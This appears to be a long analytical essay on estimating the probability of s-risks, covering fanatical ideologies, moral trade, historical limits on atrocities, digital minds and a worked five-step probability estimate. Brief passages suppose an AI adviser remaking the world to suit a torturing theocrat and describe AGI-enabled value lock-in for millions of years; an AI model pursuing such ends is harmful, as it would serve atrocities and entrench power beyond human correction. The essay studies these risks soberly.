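The survey is weaker evidence about who will control powerful systems. Support for creating hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with several signs of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37. If sadists and fanatics are unusually good at seizing power, rulers may be more punitive than the public. But these correlations are modest, and nobody has asked heads of government or the directors of AI companies the survey's questions.

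### Whether reflection would change fanatics

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same view. They argue that people with different values now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of them, disagreements about what to do next will matter more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

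If there are no moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people with different starting points to converge. Two people might both become utilitarians who care only about pleasant experiences and still disagree about which experiences are best. Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much, because we judge it by modern values, and history would look like progress toward whatever values it had produced. Much of that progress was also driven by the victims' own campaigns. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and developers could design digital minds that never complain about how they are treated.

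However, they are asking whether people would agree closely enough to create a future near the best possible one. Avoiding an s-risk requires much less agreement. The two utilitarians who can't agree on the best kind of bliss would both oppose torture, and so would most of their opponents. The case against convergence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that we will reach utopia than to doubt that we will avoid extreme suffering.

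Fanatics are the most important exception. The usual hope is that an AI system would serve what people would want if they knew more and were "more the people they wished they were", as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* replies that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, not more open-minded. It imagines a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, an AI adviser would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An adviser whose job is to give him what he wants might instead reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

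Ordinary followers are more promising candidates for reform. Many join for a sense of meaning or because of group pressure, and Althaus and his co-authors think many could change. They also suggest telling fanatics that if their beliefs are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. That might persuade some people to start reflecting, but a ruler could stop as soon as he disliked the results. In the World Values Survey, more than 50 percent of Iranians and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Most of them are surely not fanatics, but their answers suggest that many people would reject the idea that new evidence should change their deepest beliefs.

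### Paying people to stop

People who never agree could still make a moral trade, in which each side gives up something it cares little about for something it considers more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a conventional utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible and would take the other galaxies. Both groups could get nearly everything they want. In Forethought's account, this kind of compromise is the most likely route to a very good future.

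Trade works best at preventing suffering when those who cause it are indifferent to it. Suppose the majority controls 98 percent of all resources and spends them on digital workers that suffer, because workers that don't suffer would cost 1 percent more. A minority with the other 2 percent could cover the extra cost with about half of its resources. If painless workers cost 10 percent more, everything the minority has would pay for only about a fifth of the switch.

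When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would gradually free their slaves, but none accepted.

Payment can also encourage the harm it is meant to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that anyone can buy a caged bird and set it free. In parts of Asia, trappers catch wild birds to sell to people who want to release them. If owners of digital minds learned that compassionate people would pay to relieve suffering, some might create more of it.

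Fanatics are harder to pay off. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they often see compromise as betrayal, and that no arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. This is true of the Nazis' final aim but not of everything they did. In 1944, SS officers in Budapest let nearly 1,700 Jews leave by train in return for money and valuables. That was far too few to alter the outcome. In the same months, German and Hungarian officials deported more than 400,000 others, most of them to Auschwitz.

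Trade also requires that people who object to the suffering have something to offer, which they don't if one ruler controls everything. And a majority could outlaw the arrangement a minority wants to pay for.

### The dispute over expected value

DiGiovanni disputes both Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ethical premises and their predictions about future civilisations. He concludes that the expected value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive, and that reducing s-risks is a more promising goal. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also argue that this expected value could be negative.

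The two sides could agree about what future agents will be like and still disagree about whether the future will be good overall. Suppose 99 percent of future resources support happy lives and 1 percent supports torture. If a unit of resources used for torture does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for happy lives does good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. If it does 10 times as much, the total is 99 − 10 = +89. Historical evidence can't determine which ratio is right, because that is partly an ethical question. For estimating s-risks, the total matters less than the share of resources that supports torture.

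The argument that wiser descendants can decide for themselves is also weakest where we most need it, because a civilisation governed by fanatics might not use its extra knowledge at all. The argument is stronger if those in power care about suffering, since they would probably use that knowledge well.

MacAskill has become more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 percent of what it could be. The Forethought essay reports that his estimate rose to nearly 10 percent and then settled between 5 and 10. Even 10 percent is low enough to show that he, a leading defender of the asymmetry in motives, doesn't think it guarantees a good outcome. The estimates don't measure expected suffering, though, because most of the shortfall could be missed happiness.

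### When to set history aside

A forecaster can discount a past atrocity as evidence about the future if more rational or benevolent agents would lack its cause. Where people did harm only as a means to something else, whether future agents do the same depends as much on the cost of a harmless method as on their character. Cheap substitutes and rational planning would not stop people who think the suffering is deserved. Threats can also arise between agents who would all prefer that nobody suffered.

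The best evidence of benevolence is how people or AI systems behave when being kind means giving something up and nobody can punish them for cruelty. This evidence should concern the victims in question, since many people who are kind to their neighbours do not care about chickens. High intelligence, wealth and admirable statements of principle are poor substitutes for such evidence.

The assumption also has to hold for nearly everyone with power, since fanatics who controlled only 1 percent of a vast population could have more victims than any past regime. As with changed norms, a forecaster has to account for the chance of being wrong. Even if rational or benevolent agents would eliminate a risk, the forecaster would need to be 99.9 percent confident that such agents will be in charge to divide the historical estimate by a thousand, and nothing we know about future agents justifies anything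 close to that confidence.

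## Accounting for death, population and time as limits on past suffering

Some limits on past atrocities did not depend on anyone's reason or kindness. Stalin's prisoners died, his police had only the Soviet population to arrest, and he himself died in March 1953. If technology removed limits like these, people no worse than Stalin could cause far more suffering than he did. How much more depends on which limits actually kept past totals down, and some were weaker than one might expect.

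### Victims, duration and intensity

To find the total suffering in an atrocity, we would multiply how long each victim suffered, $d$, by how intensely, $i$, and add up the results for all $N$ victims:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{N} d_j\, i_j$$

A quicker method is to multiply the number of victims by their average duration and average intensity of suffering, but this overstates the total if the worst treatment kills people soonest. If one prisoner suffers at intensity 10 for a year and dies, while another suffers at intensity 1 for 19 years, the true total is 10 + 19 = 29. The average duration is 10 years and the average intensity is 5.5, so the quicker method gives 2 × 10 × 5.5 = 110.

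There is no agreed unit for the intensity of suffering, so it is often easier to leave intensity out and count person-years. The drawback is that a year in a death camp then counts the same as a year in a labour colony. For an institution that keeps taking in new victims, person-years equal the average number of people held at one time multiplied by the number of years the institution lasts.

### How far death limited the total

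Death and unconsciousness end a victim's suffering, and torturers have tried to postpone both. Because some doctors were taking part in torture, the World Medical Association told doctors in 1975 not to do so. CIA medical staff later monitored prisoners during waterboarding. Medical help could prolong a session, but nobody could inflict the worst tortures on one person for decades.

When enslaved people died, slaveholders bought others to replace them, as planters did in Jamaica. Slave ships landed about a million Africans there, some of whom traders sold on to other colonies. So many of the rest died young that only about 310,000 enslaved people were living in Jamaica when Britain ended slavery in 1834.

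In North America, slavery grew mostly through births. Ships brought fewer than 400,000 Africans there directly, yet the 1860 census counted nearly 4 million enslaved people. Under a rule that Virginia adopted in 1662, children inherited their mother's status, so slavery continued long after everyone who had come on the ships was dead, and an individual's death did not limit the total time people spent enslaved. Adding up the American censuses from 1790 to 1860 gives about 136 million person-years of enslavement, or an average of roughly 2 million people over 70 years.

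### Victims bred for the purpose

A government can't persecute more people than it can reach. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years, and could not have killed more than about four times as many without invading another country. For the same reason, Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper bound on war deaths.

Farming has no such limit, because farmers breed the animals they kill. DiGiovanni reports that people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the number was above 80 billion in 2022, excluding fish, and most were chickens. The human population only about doubled between 1970 and 2020.

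A chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks. If all 80 billion animals lived only that long, they would still add up to about 9 billion animal-years every year, more than the number of people alive. We can't compare this directly with person-years in a prison camp, since nobody knows how intensely a chicken suffers compared with a human. But it shows that the total can be large even when each life is very short, if someone keeps replacing the victims.

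The number of farmed animals depends on how much meat people want and what it costs, so it could also fall. Baumann points out that meat grown from cells could make conventional animal farming obsolete.

### How long autocracies last

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says past totalitarian regimes ended because of outside enemies, internal resistance and the difficulty of finding a like-minded successor. The Nazi regime lasted 12 years and the Soviet state 74, while the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

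These famous cases aren't typical of autocracies. In 1999, the political scientist Barbara Geddes calculated that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. These averages are too low because they leave out regimes that were still in power. Even so, they make a regime that lasts centuries look very unusual.

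A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. But a surviving regime can treat people very differently under its next leader. Khrushchev kept the one-party state but released most of Stalin's slave labourers and had far fewer people killed.

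In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether a change of leader affects the economy. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each of 57 leaders died in office from illness or an accident. They chose these deaths because their timing is close to random, whereas a bad economy may cause an election or a coup.

Economic growth changed more than chance would explain after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders died. The effect was strongest where no parties or legislature restrained the autocrat. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. But some other countries grew more slowly after their leader died, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, notes that we can't infer much about any particular leader from the result.

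Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders died, though wars are rare enough that they could have missed a change. They didn't study torture or political imprisonment. Their evidence supports treating an autocrat's death as a fresh draw from the possible successors, who may be better or worse. Stalin's death was likely to help the people living under him, because most of his possible successors were less brutal.

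### What happens when a ruler stops ageing

Suppose a terror regime has a 1 percent chance each year of falling to a war or revolt. Each ruler dies after 20 years, and each successor has a 30 percent chance of ending the terror. The terror will last about 43 years on average. If the ruler never dies, the average rises to only 100 years, because a war or revolt will still eventually end the regime. For the average to reach 10,000 years, the yearly chance of a war or revolt ending the regime would also have to drop to 0.01 percent.

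Removing one limit lets total suffering rise only until it reaches the next limit. Longer lives for dictators would have mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union and China, where Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat, but very little in Nazi Germany, which lost a war after 12 years.

### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He concedes that there are few cases to learn from, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one case. But he thinks most of the evidence suggests the regimes could have lasted much longer.

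Caplan mainly argues that totalitarian regimes were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao stayed firmly in power while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. The Politburo could have kept Gorbachev from becoming leader by considering only hardliners, and Mao could have had Deng Xiaoping killed.

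The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. Caplan infers that totalitarianism would be most stable under a world government, because there would be no other countries to compare it with and no rivals to catch up with. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*, could also be fairly stable.

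When Caplan posted extracts from his draft on Econlib (2005), one reader offered ancient Egypt as a state that had lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure to change. Egypt is a weak example because no single regime lasted that long. Its style of kingship continued through about thirty dynasties and several foreign conquests and collapses of central government.

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years, and then last for at least another 1,000, at 5 percent. He also gave conditional estimates:

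| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These numbers imply that Caplan gave world government at most a 20 percent chance, since 25 percent of anything higher would exceed 5 percent. They are one economist's guesses, which he offers to make disagreements clearer. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 percent. That is compatible with Caplan's figure, because a steady risk that adds up to 5 percent in 1,000 years is about 0.5 percent per century. But the agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because 80,000 Hours cites Caplan and its own estimate includes a guess that a dictator who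 tried to entrench himself with the necessary technology would succeed 5 percent of the time.

### Technologies that could lift the limits

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because Stalin's successors kept the Soviet Union afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technology that would solve the problem of succession. A ruler might live for centuries, or a party might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep secret sceptics out of its leadership. He adds that drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile, which would reduce the regime's need for brutality. A longer-lasting tyranny therefore doesn't necessarily cause proportionally more suffering, because the suffering might be less intense.

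Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could remove several of these limits. A computer could copy one mind a billion times without waiting for anyone to grow up. It could restore a mind that had broken down, so death and unconsciousness would no longer end the suffering. It could also run a mind faster than a brain. At 100 times human speed, a digital mind would experience 1,000 years in ten calendar years, so a victim could suffer for a very long time even under a short-lived regime.

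Automated enforcers could remove the need for human guards. Space settlement would raise the limit on population and make help harder to send. A call for help from the nearest star beyond the sun would take more than four years to reach Earth. DiGiovanni warns that such distances could make it much harder for separate civilisations to cooperate on preventing s-risks. They would also make it harder for one ruler to control every settlement.

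In a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed argument that someone could hold all these conditions in place. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. Such lasting entrenchment of values or institutions is called lock-in.

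Part of the argument relies on error correction. Suppose a computer stores each piece of information in three places, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the computer goes by the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies fail, a chance of about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001 percent. Human institutions have no equivalent, since each generation has to teach its values to the next. An AI system could also consult a stored copy of itself from centuries earlier to check whether its aims had changed.

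Besides storing its values, the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued them and enough power to defeat every rival, both of which are harder than storage. The report mainly argues that lock-in is feasible, which doesn't show that it is likely. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest points in its author's case for the importance of this century, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report fills in much of what was missing, though no institution has ever tested its claims.

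### Objections

Digital minds may not be conscious, in which case they can't suffer. Baumann says that most experts agree digital sentience is possible in theory, but philosophers are more divided than this suggests. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent rejected or leaned against it. According to integrated information theory, one of the leading theories of consciousness, ordinary digital computers could not be conscious however well they imitated a brain. If that theory is right, an s-risk could not arise from the suffering of minds run on such computers, though biological victims could still suffer.

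Values also drift, and every long-lived institution we know of has changed its aims, including churches that tried hard not to. Error correction could prevent this only for values that someone has written down precisely and handed over to machines. An immortal ruler might change his mind or lose interest after 300 years, and we have no experience of anyone so old.

Rivals may also persist. Caplan wrote in 2008 that it was highly implausible that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the rest of the world. AI systems that speed up research could give a leader a larger advantage than he had in mind, but he is still right that the lead would have to last until the rivals were powerless.

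Finally, even a ruler with no rivals would have to use computing power on each suffering mind that could be used for something else. But creating a victim by copying takes few resources, so this may not deter a sadist or a fanatic.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a government holds 2 million prisoners, somewhat more than the average in Stalin's camps and labour colonies, for 25 years. That comes to 50 million person-years. If someone kept 10 billion digital minds in similar misery for 1,000 years, the total would be 10 trillion person-years, 200,000 times as many.

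If the digital case has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected total is

$$10^{13} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{7}$$

or 10 million person-years, a fifth of the historical case. The two would be equal at a chance of 1 in 200,000. A forecaster who knows only that technology could remove the old limits therefore can't tell which number is larger.

This compares a possible future with something that has already happened. Someone deciding what to prevent should instead compare the digital case with a possible future camp system. If the chance of another such system is 10 percent, its expected total is 5 million person-years, and the digital case is again twice as large.

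Everything now depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows. The digital case needs at least five things to be true: digital minds can suffer, computers can run billions of them, someone has a reason to run minds that suffer, that person has enough control to do it, and nobody stops it for 1,000 years. Suppose we give each condition the same chance, assuming that the ones before it hold:

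| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five | Expected person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 | 3.2 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 3.1 million |

Few people could confidently say whether the right number is 5 or 20 percent, but the expected total in the top row is about 1,000 times the total in the bottom row.

### Mistaking a limit for a ceiling or a forecast

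A forecaster who treats the largest past atrocity as the most that could happen assumes that all the old limits will stay in place. Until the 1920s, farmers could not keep large flocks of chickens indoors all year, because the birds got rickets without sunlight. Then farmers began adding vitamin D to the feed, and later antibiotics to control disease in crowded sheds. A forecast of future flock sizes based on the largest flock of 1900 would have been far too low.

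It is equally wrong to assume that people will do the worst thing as soon as it becomes possible. By the 1960s, nuclear weapons had removed the limit on how many people a government could kill in a day, but no government has used one in war since 1945. Farmers made money by removing the limit on how many chickens they could keep, whereas a government that started a nuclear war could expect to lose its own cities. When a technology lifts a limit on suffering, the forecaster still has to ask who would gain from going past it and what they would lose.

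## Working one estimate through from cases to probability

The claim that a cruel ideology controlling advanced technology could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale is only about what is possible. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing such suffering also needs a rough idea of how probable it is.

The estimate below divides the claim into steps and multiplies their probabilities, much as engineers calculate a reactor's chance of failure from the chances that its parts will fail. All the probabilities are illustrative. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys ways of estimating the likelihood of threats to humanity's future, including opinion polls and simplified models, and notes that each has benefits and limitations.

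### Defining the outcome

"Unprecedented suffering" is too vague to forecast. A forecasting question is clear enough if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant, a test used in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that passes easily. The forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

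This estimate is the probability that, within the next 100 years, a government with a fanatical ideology starts to cause suffering that eventually reaches 10 trillion person-years. If each of the about 117 billion people ever born had suffered severely for 40 years, the total would be under 5 trillion. An s-risk must also exceed all past animal suffering, which nobody can measure, so the threshold may be too low. To avoid circularity, a clairvoyant would have to judge whether the ideology was fanatical by what its leaders believed, not by how many people they hurt.

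Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimate. Althaus reports that Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that such a regime will control a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future, though he says he hasn't thought much about it. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because a regime that ruled a tenth of the galaxy would count under Althaus's wording but not Clare's. The definition used here doesn't require world domination either.

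### Choosing the reference class

The reference class has to include governments that committed no atrocity. Major powers are a suitable class for this claim because they will probably be among the first to have the technology. The Correlates of War project lists nine major powers since 1900, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao each governed one of them.

Three out of nine is 33 percent, but that counts Germany as fanatical for a whole century because of 12 years. A more useful figure is the chance that a major power has a fanatical government when the technology arrives. The nine countries were major powers for a combined total of about 790 calendar years. Hitler ruled in 13 of those years, Stalin in 26 (counting from 1928) and Mao in 27 (counting from 1950, when China joins the list). That makes 66 years, or about 8 percent.

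A broader count that includes Fascist Italy, Japan from 1931 to 1945 and the whole Soviet period gives 19 percent. Either way the sample is tiny, and the cases weren't independent, since Soviet support helped Mao's party win power. Both counts also cover only states, and a private company might develop the technology first.

### Splitting the claim into steps

1. *Someone can create and run billions of minds that suffer.* History is almost no help here, because this depends on consciousness and computing.
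2. *Fanatics govern a leading power that has this technology.* This is where the historical rate belongs.
3. *Nobody can stop them from using it.* The evidence is mixed. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, but no outsider stopped Stalin or Mao from terrorising people inside their own borders.
4. *They use it to cause suffering on a huge scale.* Past regimes certainly wanted to punish their enemies. None could create new victims, so we don't know whether they would have.
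5. *It goes on long enough to reach the threshold.* The worst terror under all three rulers ended within about 30 years, but calendar time is a poor guide if digital minds run much faster than brains.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, by the time fanatics governed a leading power, its courts would probably be weak and some of its alliances broken, so the chance of stopping them would be lower than it looks today.

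### Adjusting for progress without counting it twice

If a forecaster halves the 8 percent estimate three times, once each for better norms, stronger institutions and more reasonable agents, it falls to 1 percent.

This is correct if the three protections work independently. But suppose they all depend on liberal democracy surviving, and that it has a 50 percent chance of doing so. If it survives, any one of the three is enough to keep fanatics out of power, and if it collapses, none of them works. Anyone who studied one protection alone would correctly find that it halves the risk. All three together also only halve it, because they work in the same cases. The estimate should then fall to 4 percent rather than 1 percent. Protections that share only some causes would leave a risk between 1 and 4 percent.

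The 8 percent also has some of the progress built into it. On the narrow count, no major power has had a fanatical government since Mao died in 1976, and better norms may be part of the reason. From 1900 to 1976, the rate was about 14 percent. A forecaster who halves the 8 percent is giving norms credit twice for the same quiet decades, while halving the 14 percent gives them credit once and leaves 7 percent. (Stopping the count at the last case does make the earlier rate look somewhat high.)

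Double counting can also inflate an estimate of risk. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60 percent of the deaths in its data on mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and 69 percent to fanatical actors. These shares add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of the deaths must be in both groups. Raising an estimate once because a regime is totalitarian and again because it is fanatical would count many of the same deaths twice.

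### Combining the steps and varying them

The middle column below uses the 7 percent for the second step. The low figure for that step is half of 8 percent, and the high figure is the broader count of 19 percent with no discount. The other rows are guesses.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology exists | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Fanatics govern a power that has it | 4% | 7% | 19% |
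| Nobody can stop them | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| They cause suffering on a huge scale | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| It lasts long enough | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 44 |

For the middle column, the calculation is

$$0.3 \times 0.07 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0005$$

The highest total is about 11,000 times the lowest. The second step, which history informs best, contributes a factor of less than five to that range. Even if historians settled that step, the highest total would still be 2,400 times the lowest. Studying whether anyone could stop such a government, and what it would want to do, would therefore probably improve the estimate more than further study of the twentieth century.

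### Keeping different worlds apart

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a world in which several democracies share the lead in technology and the risk is 0.1 percent. There is a 20 percent chance of a world in which one ruler controls most of it and the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.08\%$$

The less likely world contributes two percentage points of this total. A forecaster who considered only the most likely future would report 0.1 percent, about a twentieth of the total. Halving the risk in the less likely world would lower the total by one percentage point, compared with 0.04 points for halving it in the likely world.

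The same is true of the five-step estimate. Suppose its three columns describe three kinds of world, each with a one-in-three chance. The overall risk is then 0.78 percent, about 15 times the middle column, and 98 percent of it comes from the high column. A forecaster who averaged each row first and then multiplied the averages would get 0.11 percent, a seventh of the correct answer, because averaging first leaves out the fact that the dangerous conditions tend to occur together.

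### Using one past case as an analogy

Many people skip rates and compare the future with a single case, such as Stalin's Soviet Union. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advise people who do this to write down the likenesses and differences before drawing a lesson. They also suggest separating what is known about the present situation from what is unclear or presumed, and asking which new facts would change their minds.

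In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to the South. They often cited Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, as proof that giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war. But Khong found that the Korean War influenced them most. They concluded from it that American troops could save the South, and that attacking the North too hard might bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea in 1950. That would explain why they chose to escalate gradually.

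George Ball, a senior State Department official, had listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam in October 1964. In Korea, the United States had a UN mandate, a stable ally and an open invasion to repel, and in Vietnam it had none of these. His colleagues mostly dismissed the list. Khong attributes this to people choosing analogies for their surface resemblance and then interpreting new information to fit. He argues that leaders didn't use analogies only to sell decisions they had already made, because they used them in private too and the Korean analogy fits the particular option they chose.

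In the worked claim, the feared regime resembles Stalin's in obvious ways, such as having a doctrine that nobody may question and enemies who supposedly deserve whatever happens to them. Some of the differences raise the figure for a step, and others lower it. Stalin faced rivals with large armies, so the figure for the third step should be higher for a regime without such rivals. He also wanted his prisoners' labour, a motive that a regime would lack if its machines worked better than any prisoner, so the figure for the fourth step should be lower. The lists of similarities and differences help a forecaster see which number each difference should change, but they don't produce a probability.

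### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered which borders would change. The score was the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

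| Average error | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons clearly did better than the others and also beat a simple rule that always predicted the true average rate. Experts on borders had no advantage. For both topics, accuracy fell over longer periods, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

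This is good evidence that some political forecasts have some value even after 25 years. But the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. To give them a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects, unlike a fanatical government with a new technology.

The study is even less informative about small probabilities. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years at 11 percent on average, while the others put it at 18 percent. There was no attack, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the experts would have scored worse if one had happened.

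To show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, a forecaster would need about 3,000 comparable cases in which the harm did not occur, by the rule of three. Nobody has close to that many for s-risks. A forecaster can therefore fairly report the five-step estimate as "somewhere between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 40", but "0.0525 percent" would be absurdly precise.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that most people raised their estimates too slowly as the period got longer. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to

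$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

over a century, so estimates for different periods need converting before anyone compares them.

### Published probabilities

Numerical estimates of s-risks are hard to find. A large database by Aird (2020) groups estimates of existential risk under headings such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, but has no heading for s-risks. The existential risk estimates themselves vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about 10 percent, and James Fodor, replying to him, put it at 0.05 percent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose estimates are also in the database, said of his own numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, so agreement between them would prove little.

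The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* says that nobody can calculate a precise probability for s-risks, but that treating it as negligible would be unreasonable. Its reasons include two of Baumann's, the many independent pathways and the historical precedents. Having many pathways is a weaker reason than it seems, because ten independent ones with a one-in-a-million chance each have a combined chance of only about 1 in 100,000. Several of the pathways also depend on the same conditions, such as a vast future population, so they aren't fully independent.

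Some writers give only comparisons. Max Daniel argued in his 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, since DiGiovanni is discussing only the worst cases.

The closest published estimates, for lasting totalitarianism, also differ widely. Caplan's 5 percent for a world totalitarian government is 1,500 times Clare's 1 in 30,000, though Caplan required it to last only 1,000 years.

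These estimates rest only partly on history. Caplan reasoned from why the Soviet and Chinese regimes had softened. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* asks whether totalitarian regimes will arise, whether one could dominate the world, and whether it could last forever. The twentieth century offers several cases for the first question and none for the other two. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* says that little has been written on the topic and that its views could easily change. A permanent dictatorship wouldn't necessarily be an s-risk, since it might rule fairly few people or rule fairly mildly.

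### Questions for judging someone else's estimate

1. What would count as the outcome, and by when? If two readers could disagree about whether it had happened, the number has no clear meaning.
2. How many cases ended without an atrocity? A list on which every case ended in one can't give a rate.
3. Which steps have no precedent? Be suspicious if the historical examples all support one step and the author sounds equally sure of the rest.
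4. Do the adjustments depend on the same thing? A warning sign is a row of separate discounts with no mention of what would make them fail together.
5. Does the number cover more than one kind of world? An author who describes only the most likely future has probably left out most of the risk.
6. What are the differences from the past case? If the author lists only likenesses, the analogy is untested.
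7. How precise is the answer? Guessed inputs can't justify two decimal places.
8. How much does the answer move when the weakest guess changes? If the author gives a single figure and no range, try the calculation again with that guess ten times smaller.
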